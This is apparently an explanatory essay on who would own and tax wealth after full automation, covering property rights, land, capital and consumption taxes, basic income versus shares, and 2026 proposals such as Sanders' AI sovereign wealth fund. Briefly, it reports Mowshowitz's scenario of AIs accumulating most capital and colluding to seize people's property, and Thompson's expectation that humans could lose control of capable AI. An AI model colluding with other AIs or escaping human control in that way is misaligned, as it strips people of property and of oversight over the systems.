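Owners can keep their fortunes after full automation only if someone still enforces their property rights. China's landlords lost their estates because a new government stopped recognising their ownership, even though the land was as productive as before. Whoever enforces property rights after automation will also decide how heavily to tax owners.

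### Why states look after their citizens

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, argues that states treat people well partly because they need them. Skilled workers and inventive companies make an industrial state stronger, so it pays for schools and allows a good deal of freedom. In Scott Alexander's summary of the argument on Astral Codex Ten, educated workers eventually become powerful enough to demand democracy, then use it to demand a share of the wealth. Feudal lords had less reason to be generous because they could live on rents from illiterate peasants.

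If machines do all the work, educating people no longer makes a state richer, and a rival that spends the money on data centres instead may pull ahead. Citizens also lose much of their leverage. A strike achieves little when robots run the power stations, and a ruler with robot soldiers doesn't have to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Laine's main worry is that people would depend on the state's benevolence and could do little if it ended. He is less worried about poverty, since a very rich state could support everyone cheaply.

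This argument should worry shareholders too. A government that controls the machines and doesn't need workers may not need private investors either.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson doubts that highly capable AI would remain under both human control and the property laws of 2025. He finds it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If they kept control and everything became abundant, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

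Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel also assume, without saying so, that people will still own most capital and be able to make sensible decisions about it. He argues that AIs will find it hard to trade or run businesses if the law doesn't let them own things. If it does, he expects them to end up with most of the capital, and they might then agree to respect each other's property while seizing people's. He notes that rich groups without political power have often lost their property this way.

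These doubts weaken forecasts about who will own galaxies more than they weaken forecasts for the first decade or two after automation, when existing courts and officials might still be in place.

### Whether voters could keep control

Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with a robot army could suppress a revolution more easily, but they think democracy could survive. In their view, people can have power because their work is needed for production or because they can destroy things. Automation removes the first kind of power, but AI might spread the second, for example by helping more people to engineer dangerous viruses. They argue that a society could deliberately give citizens enough power to demand a say, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs no longer kept them fit, though they don't recommend letting people blackmail each other with viruses.

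This is the weakest part of their reply. As one reader commented under the essay, biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they would pose little threat to a state that ran on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to watch its citizens closely or want fewer of them.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give a better reason for hope, which is that almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including disabled and elderly people. But elderly people vote, most of them used to work, and the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old too. These payments therefore show that voters will support people who don't work, but they don't show that voters would stay in charge.

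Alexander thinks governments would quite likely intervene. Voters who reject wealth taxes while capitalism drives growth might feel differently about taxing immortal, unemployed plutocrats. The outcome would depend heavily on whom the AIs obeyed. He suggests that the US government could ask AI companies to instruct their models to obey the government over the company when the two conflict. This would make taxes easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier for a government to ignore its voters.

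If democracy lasts, Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in some ways. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Mowshowitz also expects that voters would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they kept real control. Today's fortunes would therefore last only if governments protected property reliably but taxed it lightly.

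### Taxing land and other fixed resources

The best thing to tax depends on what is scarce. If customers preferred human workers enough to keep wages a large share of income, an ordinary income tax would still raise a lot of money. If land or minerals were scarce, governments could tax them without reducing the supply.

Suppose a solar farm earns $100 a year more on one acre than on the worst site in use, so its operator pays $100 in rent. If the government taxes the landowner $60, the owner can't raise the rent to $160, because the operator would move to the worst site. The owner keeps $40, and the acre produces as much electricity as before.

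Most of the loss falls on whoever owns the land when the government announces the tax. If land sells for $250 and a tax takes half its rent, the price drops to $125, and the next owner earns the same return as before.

Nobody would want to own land if the tax were higher than the rent, so a resource tax can't raise more than resources' share of income. In the table, average income is $100,000 per person, nobody earns wages, and the government divides the revenue equally. Income from machines has a Gini coefficient of 0.95, the figure Trammell uses as an illustration.

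| | Resource share of 5% | Resource share of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Most the tax can raise, per person | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Income left to machine owners, per person | $95,000 | $50,000 |
| Gini coefficient after the payments | 0.90 | 0.48 |

If the economy grew tenfold, the tax in the first column would also fund $50,000 for everyone, but the Gini coefficient would still be 0.90. A resource tax could therefore end poverty in a very rich economy even if resources earned only 5 percent of income, but it would greatly reduce inequality only if they earned a much larger share. Mowshowitz recommends the tax anyway, as an efficient way to raise revenue.

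Governments struggle to separate the value of land from the value of improvements such as irrigation. If they tax the irrigation too, farmers will build less of it. Cities can currently raise more than the 5 percent limit implies, because that figure leaves out urban land and people can't easily coordinate a move elsewhere. Trammell expects this extra revenue to disappear if businesses become able to move anywhere.

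Scarce chips are a harder case. A surprise tax on this year's chip profits wouldn't reduce the number of chips already made. But companies build new factories to earn such profits, so a tax that investors expect to continue would prolong the shortage.

### Taxing machines

If machines earn nearly all income, a tax on capital can raise far more than a tax on land, but it slows growth. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, and the economy grows by 18 percent. If a tax takes a quarter of that return, owners keep 30 percent and growth falls to

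(0.30 − 0.04)/2 = 0.13, or 13 percent

The tax makes saving less rewarding, so after 20 years the economy is about 12 times its original size instead of 27 times, even if the government returns the revenue in equal payments. Trammell points out that the loss is smaller today, when long-run growth comes mainly from labour-saving technology rather than saving.

In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, the tax wouldn't change long-run growth, but capital would level off about 60 percent lower than without it. This strengthens the case for taxing the resource instead, especially since the resource's share of income would be larger in such an economy than it is now.

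Trammell and Patel would accept the drawbacks of taxing capital because they think little else can stop ownership from concentrating. The tax would have to be steeper for the rich, and high returns would require a high rate. In the earlier example, one saver reinvests 90 percent of returns and the other 60 percent. If investments returned 30 percent, the government would have to take about 9 percent of the heavier saver's wealth every year to stop the gap between them from widening. With a 5 percent return, 1.5 percent would be enough.

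High returns also make capital harder to tax, because owners can move it abroad faster by investing their profits there. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor reinvests all profits in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the capital as the first after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or a year and a half at 30 percent. Robot factories would also not need local workers, so they could move to almost any country, or even to international waters or space.

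Governments have occasionally forced tax havens to cooperate. In 2010, the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Such threats work because tax havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that after automation, the country with the lowest taxes might attract so much capital that it outgrows the countries trying to punish it. Mowshowitz is less worried about capital flight, because major powers can restrict capital movements and pressure weaker countries. But he doubts that voters would still control those powers.

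Successful national taxes would still do little for countries that own hardly any machines. Their citizens would need a share of revenue collected elsewhere, which Trammell and Patel consider even more utopian.

They also propose taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. People seem to care less about money they leave behind than about money they expect to spend, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than a tax on the living. Mowshowitz objects that the very rich may no longer die. They would also require rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. Mowshowitz thinks this would cause enormous waste and that nobody could clearly define what counts as spending.

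### Taxing what people spend

A flat tax on consumption does not discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whenever people spend. Suppose a saver has $100, the tax adds 25 percent to all prices, and investments return 30 percent a year. Spending the money now buys $80 worth of goods. Waiting a year turns it into $130, which buys $104 worth, or 30 percent more, the same gain as without the tax. If the government instead took a quarter of the investment return, waiting would buy only 22.5 percent more.

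Growth in Korinek and Suh's basic model would therefore stay at 18 percent. For every $100 of capital, people consume about $22 in the first year, so the consumption tax raises $5.50. A tax that takes a quarter of capital's return raises $10. But the consumption tax brings in more after about 14 years because the economy grows faster under it. People have to trust that the rate will stay the same, though, since they would put off spending if they expected a cut.

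The drawback is that people who rarely spend would rarely pay the tax. In the example with two savers, the one who reinvests more would pull ahead as fast as without it. If the government shares out the revenue equally, some recipients will invest part of it, which slows the concentration of ownership. Trammell writes that capital would still eventually become completely concentrated. To prevent that, a person's lifetime tax bill would have to rise faster than their wealth.

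The economist Tom Holden replied to Trammell and Patel that inequality in consumption matters, rather than inequality in wealth. If so, a consumption tax may be enough, because it funds everyone's needs without slowing growth. But it doesn't address concerns about power, because an owner who consumes little pays almost no tax and can still decide what the robots build. Mowshowitz adds that AIs may not consume in the usual sense, so the tax could fall on people while AIs went on accumulating capital.

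### Cash or shares

Governments also have to decide how to distribute the money, separately from how to raise it. For example, a government could tax consumption and use the revenue to buy everyone shares. Trammell and Ho compare the main schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | Private owners |
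| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Private owners, within laws that voters can influence |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The government, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Citizens, as shareholders |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Their own machines, with a device to shut them down | Citizens directly |

The kill switches are a thought experiment about replacing the power to strike. People could turn off some machines, just as workers can now strike, although Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the switches could be extremely dangerous.

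Imas objects to basic income on political grounds. He told Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, that if people depend on a cheque, "it really matters who's in power." People can earn a wage under a government that dislikes them, but that government could stop their basic income. He thinks shares would be safer, because their owners would have the same property rights as any other investor.

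Owning shares is somewhat more secure than relying on government payments, mainly because confiscating shares would threaten other investors too and give them a reason to resist. The advantage is limited, since a government that can cancel a payment can also confiscate shares. Shares and sovereign funds also keep paying if a company moves abroad, whereas a government may lose the tax revenue it needs for a basic income.

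It is hard to know which companies' shares to give people. Patel asked what would happen if the government gave everyone shares in Anthropic, but an unknown robotics company then took over the market. Imas agreed that this is a serious risk. He also said that shares would take too long to help someone who loses a job this year, so governments would probably need several schemes at once.

People could buy their own shares with a basic income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might buy shares for them instead: people may save too little, widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large fund can make investments that small savers can't.

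Shares would protect people's income better than they would protect people's influence. Suppose a family receives $100,000 of shares that return 30 percent a year and lives on the $30,000. If total capital grows by 18 percent a year, then after 20 years the family's fraction of all capital will have fallen to one twenty-seventh of what it was. A basic income set at a fixed percentage of national income would have grown 27-fold over the same period.

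A sovereign fund could avoid this by saving more than private owners do. If it earned 30 percent a year and paid out 5 percent of its value, it would grow by 25 percent a year, and its size relative to private fortunes would double about every 12 years. But the officials running it would control more and more of the economy, which raises Imas's worry again.

### Proposals and programmes by late 2026

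Some places already share out income from capital. Alaska's sovereign fund pays residents a dividend, and Norway's pays for public services. The United States has enacted a very small version of basic capital, Trump Accounts, which give newborns $1,000 to invest.

The most ambitious formal proposal for AI is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a sovereign wealth fund. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could initially pay every American just over $1,000 a year, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would pay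 out 5 percent of its value each year, and some of that money could also go to health care, education and housing.

Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* gives them several goals, including worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency. These goals could conflict, because slowing a dangerous AI project might reduce the dividend. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives.

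The bill has little chance of passing while Republicans are in power, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of 2 percent of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, and notes that owning it would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. If the stake paid out 5 percent a year, each American would get less than $10 annually.

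OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to US public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At the valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic sought in November, 5 percent stakes in both would be worth about $130 billion in total, enough to pay roughly $20 a person each year. Payments from stakes this small would matter only if the companies became many times more valuable.

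Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments might need to fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax, according to *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026). He also wants tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs.

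In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne calls for a national fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth (Byrne, 2026). The government launched a £500 million AI fund in 2026, but it is meant to support domestic start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, not to pay dividends to citizens.
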